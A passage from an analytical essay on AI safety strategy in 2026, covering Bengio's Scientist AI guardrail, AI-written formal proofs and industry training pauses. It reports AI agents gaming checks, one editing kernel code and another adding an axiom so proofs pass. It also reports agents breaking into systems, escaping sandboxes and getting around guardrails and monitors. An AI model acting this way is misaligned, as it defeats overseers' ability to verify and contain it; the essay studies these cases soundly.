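2. The guardrail looks for explanations that bear on the risk. It gives a 97% chance that the package is genuine and a 3% chance that an attacker has tampered with it.
3. It estimates the chance of a serious outage in each case: 0.1% with a genuine package and 40% with a tampered one.
4. It averages the two: 0.97 × 0.1% + 0.03 × 40% = 1.3%.
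5. The hospital has set a limit of 1%, so the guardrail blocks the installation and asks a human.

People may disagree about what counts as a serious outage, and the guardrail can also account for this. In a stricter variant from the 2025 paper, it raises a warning if the action would plausibly cause harm under any reasonable reading of the safety rule.

The 2026 version of the test compares acting with not acting:

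Δ = ln(p₁ / (1 − p₁)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

Here p₁ is the probability of harm if the action goes ahead, and p₀ is the probability if it doesn't. The guardrail blocks the action if Δ reaches a threshold, α. If the hospital has a 0.2% chance of an outage without the package, Δ is 1.9, so installing the package multiplies the odds of an outage by 6.6. With a threshold of 1, the guardrail would block the package, because it blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

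Because this test measures relative change, it is strict about rare harms and lenient about likely ones. An action that raises the chance of harm from 30% to 40% has a Δ of only 0.44 and would pass. This is awkward for a stabilization AI, which may have to work when the background danger is high. The 2026 paper also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice. It says that other situations, which surely include defending people against a rogue AI, need a separate analysis.

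Small risks can also add up. The guardrail would approve ten actions that each have a Δ of 0.9, but if their effects add, together they raise the odds of harm about 8,100-fold, from one in a million to almost 1%. Bengio and colleagues set a second limit for the whole deployment, but they don't specify how to divide it among individual actions.

An agent can also get past the guardrail by trying repeatedly. If the guardrail misses 1% of harmful actions and the agent submits 100 independent variants, there is a 63% chance that at least one gets through. The 2025 paper suggests using extra computing power at run time to find and close gaps in the guardrail. Operators would also be wise to suspend an agent after a few refusals.

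### A quicker start and a weaker guarantee

Bengio's team planned two versions from the start so that they would have something to offer whenever the danger arrived. The quick version would be an existing language model, fine-tuned to produce short explanations and estimates of risk. The slow version would be a new model, trained from scratch with the method described above to avoid the human-like goals that existing models may have absorbed.

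The quick version skips most of the work that made the Open Agency Architecture slow. It doesn't need a formal description of the world, and users can describe harm in ordinary words. The guardrail can also give estimates on questions for which nobody knows how to write a formal rule, such as whether a message would manipulate its reader. One critic of Dalrymple's plan had no idea how to begin a proof about manipulation.

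The drawback is that users cannot check whether 3% was the right chance of tampering, as they could check a proof certificate with a program. If the guardrail had estimated 1%, the total risk would have been 0.5% and the hospital would have installed the package. Proofs also rest on assumptions, but engineers can find and dispute a number in a formal model, whereas the guardrail's estimate comes out of a neural network.

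Checking a model's estimates for consistency can reveal some errors. A model can estimate the risk directly or by averaging over explanations, as in the hospital example, and a well-trained Scientist AI should get the same answer both ways. Matching answers can still be wrong, since a model that always underestimates the chance of tampering can be consistent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether today's frontier models already give matching answers without special training. It cites earlier work in which language models broke simpler rules, such as the rule that the chances of an event and its opposite add up to 100%. A guardrail built from such a model may have the same weakness, along with any goals left over from its original training.

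For the version trained from scratch, the 2026 paper has a mathematical argument about the training process. It bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

If all the predictors that training could start from are grouped by how far their answers are from the ideal ones, R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group. C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The authors expect R to be tiny because the kinds of harm they consider take many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail monitors a mental-health chatbot, and severe harm follows only if the guardrail wrongly approves 100 replies to each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is 10^−20,000.

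They offer this as an illustration. The theorem does not assume independence, but the number is so small because the illustration does. A predictor with one blind spot, say for a certain kind of flattery, could make all 10,000 errors for the same reason, and then the share might be close to 1%. The paper acknowledges that nobody can compute R or C directly in practice, and that experiments could refute a small value of R but not confirm one. It also excludes misuse and uncoordinated honest mistakes caused by too little data or computing power. So the theorem gives researchers something to test, but a hospital can't yet use it to decide whether to trust a particular guardrail.

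### LawZero's first eighteen months

LawZero started with $30 million and more than 15 researchers, according to Bloomberg's *AI Pioneer Launches Research Group to Help Build Safer Agents* (2025). It had about 30 staff in 2026, according to Wikipedia. In August 2025, it received a grant from the Gates Foundation for work on safety benchmarks and algorithms (LawZero, 2025). In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from the chip company NVIDIA, but did not say how much (LawZero, 2026).

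In September, Canada and Germany promised far more money, up to 300 million Canadian dollars. LawZero (2026) plans to use it to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and obtain computing power. Two Canadian partners, Hypertec and 5C, will help LawZero build its own computing infrastructure in Canada.

Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a Canadian magazine article from November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. This is the only dated milestone, and the article gives no date for a model trained from scratch. It also puts the launch funding at $40 million, presumably the same sum in Canadian dollars. If so, the two governments' promise is worth up to seven and a half times LawZero's launch funding.

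The published results are mostly theoretical. The 2026 paper leaves the main empirical tests to future work. It also describes what preparing the training data must achieve, but doesn't give a finished algorithm for doing it. The lack of a finished algorithm is a large gap because the design relies on separating facts from claims across an enormous body of text.

LawZero also lists an experiment by Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues on existing models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, by switching part of it off or adding random noise. They asked the model multiple-choice questions about which sentence they had disturbed and how. All the models easily identified the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. With examples in the prompt, they could also learn to tell the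 two disturbances apart. The largest Qwen model could do this to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

This matters for safety because some developers switch off parts of a network during training. A model that notices this might be able to tell training from ordinary use and behave differently. But the experiment does not test a Scientist AI or a guardrail. So by December 2026, LawZero had not yet demonstrated its method in a laboratory, which is the first of the four meanings of "ready".

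### Keeping up with the agents

Bengio has been hopeful about the timing but has given no dates. He told Fortune he was increasingly confident that the work could succeed within a reasonable time, according to Infobae's *Uno de los ‘padrinos de la IA’ afirma haber hallado una solución* (January 2026). HotNews.ro's *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, on the same interview, adds that his optimism about humanity's future had grown "by a big margin" over the previous year. The 2025 paper is more guarded, conceding that only short-term measures with weaker assurances could be ready before uncontrolled AI becomes a near-term risk.

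He also wants governments to act in the meantime. The 2025 paper calls for legislation and international treaties. Pravda.Ru's *Yoshua Bengio and LawZero Advocate for Regulating Compute to Slow AI Development*, a thin source, reports that he wants governments to slow the development of the most powerful systems by regulating the computing power used to train them. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026), an article for Transformer, he urges researchers who care about safety to quit those companies. So he is not relying on LawZero to outpace frontier companies working at full speed.

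Scientist AI would probably lose a race against unsafe frontier systems. A demonstration in 2027 would come in the year when Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher. It also wouldn't provide a guardrail for the best agents. Bengio thinks a guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that, at LawZero's launch, he said the aim was to prove the method so that donors, governments or AI laboratories would then pay to train it at frontier scale. Even 300 million Canadian dollars may not remove the need for that further funding.

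Starting from models that anyone can download wouldn't help much either. They already trail the best closed models by months, and the guardrail would fall further behind while LawZero fine-tuned it. A guardrail that always arrives months after the agent is too late to prevent loss of control.

A frontier company could shorten that delay by fine-tuning its own newest model as a guardrail before letting agents based on the same model do any work. The guardrail would then be about as capable as the agent, but the two might share blind spots. This looks like the fastest way to get some protection, and also the one furthest from Bengio's original idea.

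The slow version needs a frontier company, or a government with comparable computing power, to devote a large training run to it. Bengio and colleagues argue that more computing power should make Scientist AI both more accurate and safer, while citing evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as they grow. This argument might appeal to a company, but nobody has tested the claim about Scientist AI at scale. Companies also make money from agents that act, so a system that only answers questions would have to be very good at it for them to switch.

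### Developers who leave it off

Users could turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action is most likely to achieve a goal, carrying it out and adding the result to the next question. The 2025 paper describes this danger and proposes that a second copy of Scientist AI check the questions and answers, and withhold any that look too risky. That can work while a responsible organisation runs the model on its own computers, but a thief who has the weights can remove the check. A Scientist AI as capable as the best agents would therefore need the same protection against theft as any other frontier system, and releasing it openly would add to the proliferation it was meant to counter.

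The guardrail also protects people only from the agents it monitors. Suppose ten developers contribute equally to a 2% yearly risk of catastrophe, and nine of them install a guardrail that prevents 95% of the catastrophes they would have caused. The yearly risk falls to 0.29%, and about 70% of what remains comes from the developer who refused. The total risk over twenty years is just under 6%, about the same as in the earlier example where a stabilization AI removed the danger after three years, but here the risk keeps accumulating. If only five developers install the guardrail, the twenty-year total is 19%. These figures are probably too low, because the developers who refuse are likely to be the more reckless ones.

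Some companies would install the guardrail voluntarily. Those whose own agents have broken into other organisations have a reason to want a second check on what their agents do, and hospitals or banks could refuse to buy agents without one. But a guardrail as large as the agent could make each action much more expensive, and every mistaken refusal interrupts the work. A developer in a close race therefore has a reason to switch it off, especially for the agents that do its AI research.

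A guardrail alone would therefore not end the acute risk period. It could come close if governments required every developer that could build a dangerous agent to use a guardrail. This requirement is still easier to accept than a ten-year halt, and Bengio and colleagues hope that countries will agree on rules more easily if they can get many of AI's benefits safely.

They also write that regulation and treaties can reduce the danger from rogue systems but cannot remove it, and that a safe superintelligent agent may be necessary to defend humanity against them. Scientist AI would first help researchers find out whether and how such an agent can be built safely. This is the only part of the plan that acts against developers who refuse every safeguard. It can begin in earnest only once Scientist AI is capable enough to do the research, which moves S well beyond the 2027 demonstration.

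Compulsory guardrails could come sooner, but inspectors would have to examine the AI systems inside companies as well as the products they sell. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in an internal test, so a rule covering only AI on sale would not have applied to them.

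## Whether AI-written proofs shorten the schedule

Scientist AI does without proofs so it can be ready sooner. That is sensible while proofs are slow to write, but frontier models have become very good at writing them. If the same models could do the rest of the work that pushed Dalrymple's plans into the 2030s, a guaranteed-safe system might be ready soon after the models that build it, or even before those models become dangerous.

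Such a system needs a world model, a specification and a proof. So far AI has sped up writing proofs far more than writing specifications or building world models.

### What a proof used to cost

The best-known verified program is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that decides which programs may use which parts of the machine. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, gives its size as 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code. The proof, published in 2009, covered 7,500 of the C lines and left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine. People wrote the proof's 200,000 lines by hand, and a computer checked them. The project took about 25 person-years, of which roughly twelve went into verifying the kernel itself and most of the rest into tools and libraries.

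That is 300 verified lines per person per year. At that rate, a program of ten million lines, much smaller than Linux, would take more than 33,000 person-years, so hardly anybody outside aviation, defence and a few similar fields considered it.

DARPA's HACMS programme tested whether such proofs keep out real attackers. Researchers developed their tools on a small open-source quadcopter, and Boeing's engineers then applied them to the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter (Fisher, *DARPA's HACMS Program*). At the start, a red team could take over the vehicles remotely (DARPA, 2025). After the engineers replaced key parts of Little Bird's software, the red team got six weeks with the aircraft and more access than a real attacker could expect. It could not disrupt the flight in any way, according to a press report quoted by the blogger Patrick Durusau. Other teams put seL4-based software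 on a ground robot and a heavy military truck (Trustworthy Systems, *SMACCM*). Kathleen Fisher, who founded HACMS, was ARIA's incoming chief executive when the agency changed the direction of its own programme in November 2025.

The proofs protected only the parts the engineers had chosen. Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017) reports that hackers might still interrupt a drone's camera through an unprotected Wi-Fi connection, although they could not reach the flight controls or the encryption from there. This is a good result for a drone, but it would be a worse one if the danger came through an unprotected part such as the camera.

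### What AI has done to the price

The early successes were in competition mathematics. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, after people translated the problems by hand into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an open model from April 2025, proved about 89% of a standard set of mostly school-level problems, but only 49 of 658 problems from the Putnam competition for university students.

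Programs are closer to what a safe system needs. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) gave models a formal specification and asked for a program together with a proof that it meets the specification. Success rates ranged from 27% in Lean to 82% in Dafny, a language designed for verified programming, on tasks that mostly need fewer than 100 lines. The paper also mentions that success rates rose from 68% to 96% in just over a year on DafnyBench, an older test in which models only restore missing hints to a program so that the checker accepts it. According to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), the 96% counts every task that at least one of the models solved, and the best single model reached about 89%.

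By July 2026 proving itself looked much less like a bottleneck. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) gave an ordinary coding agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.7, one lemma at a time and let it use any approach to the proof. If the proof checker rejected an attempt, the agent got the error message and could try again, up to thirty times. It proved all 4,257 lemmas in the core of Iris, a library for reasoning about programs that run at the same time and share memory. A single hard lemma of this kind can take an expert days. The agent also proved all 318 theorems in a library where earlier AI provers had proved about one in eight.

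But people had already stated all of those lemmas and arranged them so that later ones build on earlier ones. The human-written proofs of Iris are also public, so the model may have seen some of them in training.

The xv6 project is a better test because it began without a finished plan. xv6 is a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used AI agents to verify it within 102 days of having the idea. The proof has about 1.6 million lines and covers the compiled program, including the start-up and assembly code, so nobody has to trust the compiler. One result is that if a user types a command to print "hello world", the machine can print only those words or one of a few listed errors. The researchers also found eleven bugs in xv6, some of which could crash the kernel.

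If the two researchers worked on nothing else for 102 days, they spent a little over half a person-year, about a forty-fifth of the seL4 figure. The true saving is smaller, because they started with Iris and an official formal description of the processor, whereas the seL4 team had to build many of its own tools. They also haven't proved that one process can't spy on another, or that the machine ever produces any output. But even a tenfold saving would change which programs are worth verifying, and some of the benefit recurs. Whenever the researchers changed the kernel, an agent repaired the proofs within several hours, work they doubt human experts would have tolerated.

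OpenAI provided larger-scale evidence on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of mathematical results, all from an unreleased model. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, that the average result took the equivalent of three hours of computing in ChatGPT Pro, and that about 42% of the main results had a formal version in Lean. The day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error and revised fourteen others. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* cites a company representative as saying that about half the results were released without full verification. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a mathematician who found one paper so unintelligible that, as a journal editor,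 he would have binned it.

Formal checking could remove most errors of this sort, and it may no longer take much extra time. OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, and another 17 to formalise and verify it, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. But the builders of a safe system first have to decide what to prove, which mathematicians had settled for Navier–Stokes long before the model began.

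### Proofs of the wrong thing

Suppose a programmer asks an AI for a program that finds the largest number in a list, and the AI writes a specification that requires only that the result isn't negative. A program that always returns zero meets that specification. Given 5, 3 and 7, the program returns 0, and the proof that it meets the specification is still valid.

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, use this example to introduce a measurement. They rebuilt an existing system for generating verified code, with Opus 4.7 as its model, and ran it on simple programming problems. On one set, the checker accepted 99.1% of the programs. Only 1.9% of the accepted programs came with a proof tied to a separately defined requirement, and 94.7% had no statement of what the result should be. The system's prompt included an example without such a statement, so the figures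 are better evidence of how to count verified programs than of what the model can do. The team's own, stricter system accepts a program only if its proof refers to a defined requirement, but 11% to 15% of the programs it verified still failed hidden tests.

The verified programs in *AxDafny* (2026) failed for a different reason: they ran out of time or memory. The system verified programs for 75 of 100 easy programming tasks, but only 32 of them passed the original tests, and the other 43 ran out of time or memory. Of 52 verified programs for medium tasks, six passed and 46 ran out. None gave a wrong answer, but the proofs covered only correctness, not speed. The researchers had translated the programs into Python, which may have slowed them down. Speed matters for security tools too, since a firewall that took a minute to check each message would be useless even if it made no errors.

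Kaashoek and Zeldovich had the same division of labour when they worked on a real system. They found their agents effective at proofs but "not at all good" at introducing suitable abstractions. In the file system, for example, the agents described every function by its effect on the raw contents of the disk. These descriptions grew so long that the agents could not finish the proofs until the researchers made them reason about files and directories instead. When the researchers did not yet understand a problem, an agent could add lemmas for days without getting closer to a solution. Three parts of the project took three attempts each. The researchers' instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

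Getting proofs with little effort helped the researchers write better specifications. They would give an agent a rough specification that they expected to fail, then use the point where the proof failed to find what was missing. Reviews by other agents also saved time. One agent spent two days revising its plan for the disk cache and kept finding new problems. Two others then criticised the plan in about ten rounds over a few hours, after which the first agent finished the proofs in two hours. So specification work has also sped up, but by much less than proof writing, and with two experts in operating systems directing it.

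Their specification was also easy to agree on, because everybody wants a computer to print what the user asked for. Dalrymple's stakeholders would have to agree on how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it, and a better theorem prover would not help them do that.

### A firewall and a laboratory

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argued that people can be sure of controlling AGI only if it is provably safe. They wrote that physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely, and that people can demand a safety proof even from an AI that nobody understands. They expected such proofs to become increasingly routine through progress in automated theorem proving and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks.

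Their expectation about theorem proving has held up very well. Interpretability had produced fewer results. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a tool that examined a small neural network trained to add numbers, wrote out the network's method as an ordinary program, and proved in Dafny that the program adds any numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example.

In *Limitations on formal verification for AI safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson disputes the claim about modelling. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology are far from having complete sets of symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, no software could get accurate enough data about the starting conditions to derive strong guarantees for an AI acting in the real world. He says engineers have known this for decades, and he is puzzled that leading advocates of verification mostly dismiss it.

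Whether he is right depends on what the system has to do. For example, a verified firewall, the kind of product ARIA now hopes to demonstrate, might have to block every message that lacks a valid key. The messages, keys and program are all digital, and the processor already has a formal description, which engineers can test. Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran short programs on a software emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated chip, and checked that their model allowed every result they observed. Hardware models can still be wrong. When a proof about the memory system failed, they discovered that the official processor model allowed one processor to restore a memory entry that another had just deleted. The model's developers agreed that this was an error.

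Now take a biology laboratory in which an AI designs new proteins and robots make them. The owners want a proof that the laboratory will never produce anything that could start an epidemic. Some of the necessary rules are as easy to prove as the firewall's:

- The two doors of an airlock never open at the same time.
- The robots never carry a sealed sample out of the secure area.
- The DNA synthesiser refuses every sequence on a list of known dangers.

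The proof does not cover dangerous sequences that are missing from the list. To show that a new sequence is harmless, the world model would have to predict what it does inside a human body and whether it could spread to other people. *Formal Verification is Overrated* argues that such proposals require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, and that scientists still don't know what a large share of RNA does. The thousand years is presumably a figure of speech, and AI may speed up biology a good deal, but biologists would still need to test predictions with experiments, which have to wait for cells to grow.

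The owners could instead allow only sequences already known to be harmless. A proof could then show that the laboratory keeps to the approved list, but the list itself would rest on ordinary biology. The laboratory also could not make the new proteins it was built for.

One reply to Dickson accepted most of his specific points but reached a different conclusion. It granted that the slow spread of formal methods is some evidence of difficulty. Still, it argued that over the next decade defenders will face much more powerful adversaries and will have AI that is much better at mathematics. The results of 2026 support this argument for software, but they do not provide the missing knowledge of biology. Another reply, about chip design, described a compromise that engineers already use, which is to prove the small parts correct and test the complete chip with random inputs. One team's proof that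 a circuit divides numbers correctly took seven and a half hours of computing. The developers of seL4 also run tests, partly to check code that their proofs assume is correct.

A laboratory could make itself safer by using proofs in the same way, but it would not have the guarantee that Tegmark and Omohundro had in mind. Their claim about social systems is even further from being tested, because none of the proofs described here concerns how people behave.

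### Whether the gap closes

The inequality introduced earlier assumed that the safe system trails the first dangerous one by a fixed interval, k. If AI speeds up some kinds of work more than others, k changes. Write A for the years of proving still to do, B for the years of specifying and modelling, and C for the years until the dangerous system, all at the old pace. Let a, b and r be the factors by which each of these speeds up. Then

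k = A/a + B/b − C/r

The table uses invented numbers in which A is three years, B is three and C is four.

| What speeds up | Dangerous system | Safe system | Gap (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| Everything, twofold | 2 years | 3 years | 1 year |
| Frontier twofold, proofs twentyfold | 2 years | 3.15 years | 14 months |
| Frontier fourfold, proofs twentyfold | 1 year | 3.15 years | 26 months |
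| Frontier fourfold, proofs twentyfold, the rest twofold | 1 year | 1.65 years | 8 months |
| Proofs twentyfold, frontier unchanged | 4 years | 3.15 years | Safe system 10 months early |

Faster proofs narrow the gap only once. After a twentyfold speed-up, proving takes about eight weeks, so even an instant prover could save only those eight weeks. If the frontier then doubles its speed again while people specify and model as slowly as before, the gap ends up wider than it started. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled and the xv6 result suggest that the 14-month case is closest to conditions at the end of 2026. This is a guess, because nobody has measured how much faster specifying and modelling have become.

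An eight-month gap would still be longer than any of the estimates of L, and it leaves no time for the system to take effect. The last case in the table is the most useful. Existing models can write the proofs, so a pause in frontier development need not delay that work, and c, the share of a pause that also delays the safe system, would be low. It would also be low for specification and modelling if people can do those jobs with today's models, and the xv6 project suggests that they can for software.

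The schedule already looks short for pure software. If a team as skilled as MIT's began a similar project on 1 December 2026 and worked at the same pace, it would finish in mid-March 2027, just before the latest hacking date given earlier. But it would have verified only a small teaching system, and operators would still have to replace the systems they run today. Most of the remaining delay in hacking defence is therefore probably in D.

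Loss of control is different because F has not arrived. Models that can write expert-level proofs came first, and so far their developers have been able to regain control of them. A negative k requires such models to come before F, but it also requires a specification and a world model for an act strong enough to end the acute risk period, and there is much less evidence for those.

### Builders that nobody trusts yet

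Companies hope to use AI for safety research in general, where no checker can reject a wrong answer. Formal proofs seem to avoid that problem, because a checker rejects an invalid proof no matter who wrote it. The xv6 project shows how much protection this provides.

The agents wrote most of the intermediate specifications, which describe what each function in the kernel does. The researchers did not audit all of them and did not need to, because an error in one would normally make the final theorem impossible to prove. A human reader has to understand only that theorem and the model of the machine, and can ignore nearly all of the 1.6 million lines.

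Yet the agents did get round the task in several ways. One agent could not prove that a function for creating files was correct, because the kernel had a bug that the agent had not spotted. It changed the kernel's source code until the proof worked. On another attempt, an agent added an axiom, assuming what it could not prove. The researchers caught the changed code because the agent had no permission to alter the official version. They caught the axiom because an automatic report lists every assumption behind the final theorem. Kan and colleagues built similar barriers into their experiment, so their agent could not add axioms, leave a proof unfinished, or drop or alter a lemma it was supposed to prove.

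The worst mistake got past the proof checker. A theorem meant to show that files survive a power cut assumed that the computer always restarts with a fresh copy of the original disk, which made the theorem true but worthless. An agent had noted this in a long planning document, but the researchers had not read to the end and found out late in the project, when they asked whether all the work was finished. Nothing suggests that the agent meant to hide the problem, but an AI that did want to leave a gap would not have mentioned it in the document.

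The proof checker is also software, and a hostile agent could search its code for a flaw that lets a false proof through. One agent has already examined that code to find out why some proofs ran slowly. A second, independent checker would make such an attack harder, and Kaashoek and Zeldovich have since moved their whole proof to Lean. In doing so, they found that the Lean version of the processor model handled "and" and "or" incorrectly, so each translation needs checking as well.

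An untrusted AI can therefore do most of the work on a firewall, provided that people who understand networks write the short statement at the top and read every assumption beneath it. For the biology laboratory, the assumptions would include the whole world model, including its claims about cells, diseases and people. If AI writes such a model faster than human experts can read it, the builders can either wait for the experts, which makes S later, or have other AIs check it. In the xv6 project, reviewing agents did find errors the original agent had missed. But the reviewers would need to be independent of the agents they check, and that independence could fail, as isolation did among the 1,200 agents in OpenAI's hacking test.

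## Company leads and the pauses of 2026

If human experts have to read what AI has written before anyone can rely on it, someone has to hold back frontier development in the meantime. Without a treaty, only the AI companies or a government slowing down its own country's companies can do that. OpenAI and Anthropic both tried it in 2026, for between eleven days and at least six weeks.

### Spending a lead

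A developer that is four months ahead of everybody else can stop making its models more capable for four months, work on safety instead, and still be level with its nearest rival at the end. Researchers call this spending a lead. The lead also sets a limit on what the developer can buy. If ℓ is the lead over the next developer and p is the length of the pause, the first dangerous system arrives later by

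P = min(p, ℓ)

Suppose the leader would otherwise build that system in January 2028. A three-month pause would delay the first such system to April, but a one-year pause would delay it only to May, because a rival would have built one by then. That rival may have done no safety work.

Such a pause may gain no time against misuse, which depends on when a second developer has the capability. That date is still May, unless the rivals needed the leader's published models to catch up. Holding back a finished model helps more. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release between February and June, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post. Withholding the model did nothing to prevent loss of control, since Anthropic still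 had it.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. So one company acting alone can gain a few months, and a law that slowed every American company equally could gain perhaps six to twelve.

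Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems that can't be trusted, wrote a plan for a hypothetical AI developer called Magma. Under the plan, Magma builds more capable AI as fast as it can until its models noticeably speed up its own software research. Before then, Magma spends most of its safety budget on preparation, such as tightening security and practicing how to get useful safety research out of AI. The main safety effort comes afterwards, when AI can do much of the work, and it can last only as long as Magma's rivals stay behind.

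The *AI 2027* scenario has a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending. Its fictional company, OpenBrain, starts three to nine months ahead of its rivals. By autumn 2027, a Chinese company is only about two months behind, and OpenBrain discovers that its best model is working against it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain locks that model away, goes back to older ones, and about half a year later has a superintelligence it can trust.

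A two-month lead is too short for six months of work. In the story, the US government makes up the difference by giving OpenBrain the computing power of other American companies, so even this slowdown needs government help. It also depends heavily on AI labour. *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending* starts with a model called Safer-1, which is misaligned but thinks in plain English that its overseers can read. AIs do all the coding and most of the thinking, while people read the experiment reports and argue about them. Without the AIs, hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work.

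### When a month is worth most

Magma and OpenBrain both do most of their safety work late in the race. An argument by the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt supports this. He defines the safety tax as how much a developer must invest in safety to stay safe at each level of capability, and he expects it to rise and then fall.

He thinks the tax is low for AI about as smart as people. Such a system would struggle to gain power on its own or to run a rival research company, which takes enormous amounts of computing power. It might try to steer its developer from the inside, but the developer would be watching for this and has far more physical power. The tax has probably fallen again by the time of strong superintelligence, because researchers, most of them AIs, will have worked out how to supervise and align very smart systems. It is highest in between, at mild to moderate superintelligence.

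Safety research is also most likely to fall behind during that middle stretch, because AI improves fastest at work that a computer can score, and capability is easier to score than safety. Judging which lines of safety research are good may also take a kind of philosophical competence that AI doesn't need to build a more capable model. METR's November results on judgment tasks are consistent with this.

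Cotton-Barratt says he isn't very confident in this picture. One reader put the chance that superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default at 30 or 40%, even if it tries to do what people want. If it isn't philosophically competent, the tax might stay high.

If he is right, though, a month of delay is most useful when AI can do safety research but is not yet far more capable than the people who check it. Suppose a company has a four-month lead. If AI makes safety researchers 1.5 times as fast, they can do six months of work at the old pace in that time. If it makes them ten times as fast, they can do forty months of work.

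Anthropic published some evidence on this in August 2026, from a study in which automated researchers mitigated ten alignment failures. The result is encouraging for a company with only a few weeks for safety work, because copies of one AI can work on many faults at once. But people can assign them only the faults they have noticed. Near the peak of the safety tax, the worst failure may be one that a smarter system has hidden, and the study provides little evidence about failures of that kind.

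Saving the lead for later is also risky, because the company has to recognise the right moment and still be ahead when it comes. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to think that moment is close. In September he wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

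### OpenAI stops twice

After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It announced the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). According to its *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, and some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September. Other research continued.

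The company used the time mainly for security. It put stronger barriers around programs that run code written by a model and cut risky work off from the internet. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and testing in which its stronger models use tools. When the monitors flag a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff should stop the work unless they can show within thirty minutes that it was a false alarm.

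This monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the models it watches. A company with no computing power to spare would get a sixth less work done from those models, equivalent to stopping them for two months a year. So permanent monitoring could slow OpenAI more than the pause did.

OpenAI built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had gone wrong in July. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to break into the surrounding systems in 56% of the tests, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The two-week pause can't explain all of this large improvement, because OpenAI calls Astra's alignment the result of several long-running projects. The improvement also didn't carry over to the next model. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in internal tests had not reliably stayed within its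 authorised limits.

Despite the security work, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access on 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted. OpenAI then announced a much broader pause than before, covering all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models. The pause lasted eleven days, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*.

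During its pause, OpenAI had its own agents try to break out of their sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which they run. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October, after repairs, and that OpenAI disclosed this on 23 October. In a pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood had found other weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

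Both of OpenAI's halts ended within weeks, and its main competitor, Anthropic, did not stop with it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that days before the August announcement, Anthropic had insisted its safety measures were solid enough for it to carry on. On 31 August Anthropic reported a narrower step, saying it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. But it released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second halt.

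NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI later wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. If one leading company pauses while another keeps working, the frontier still advances at the second company's pace. The halts may have made OpenAI's models easier to contain, but they probably added only days, if anything, to P for the industry.

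### Six weeks at Anthropic

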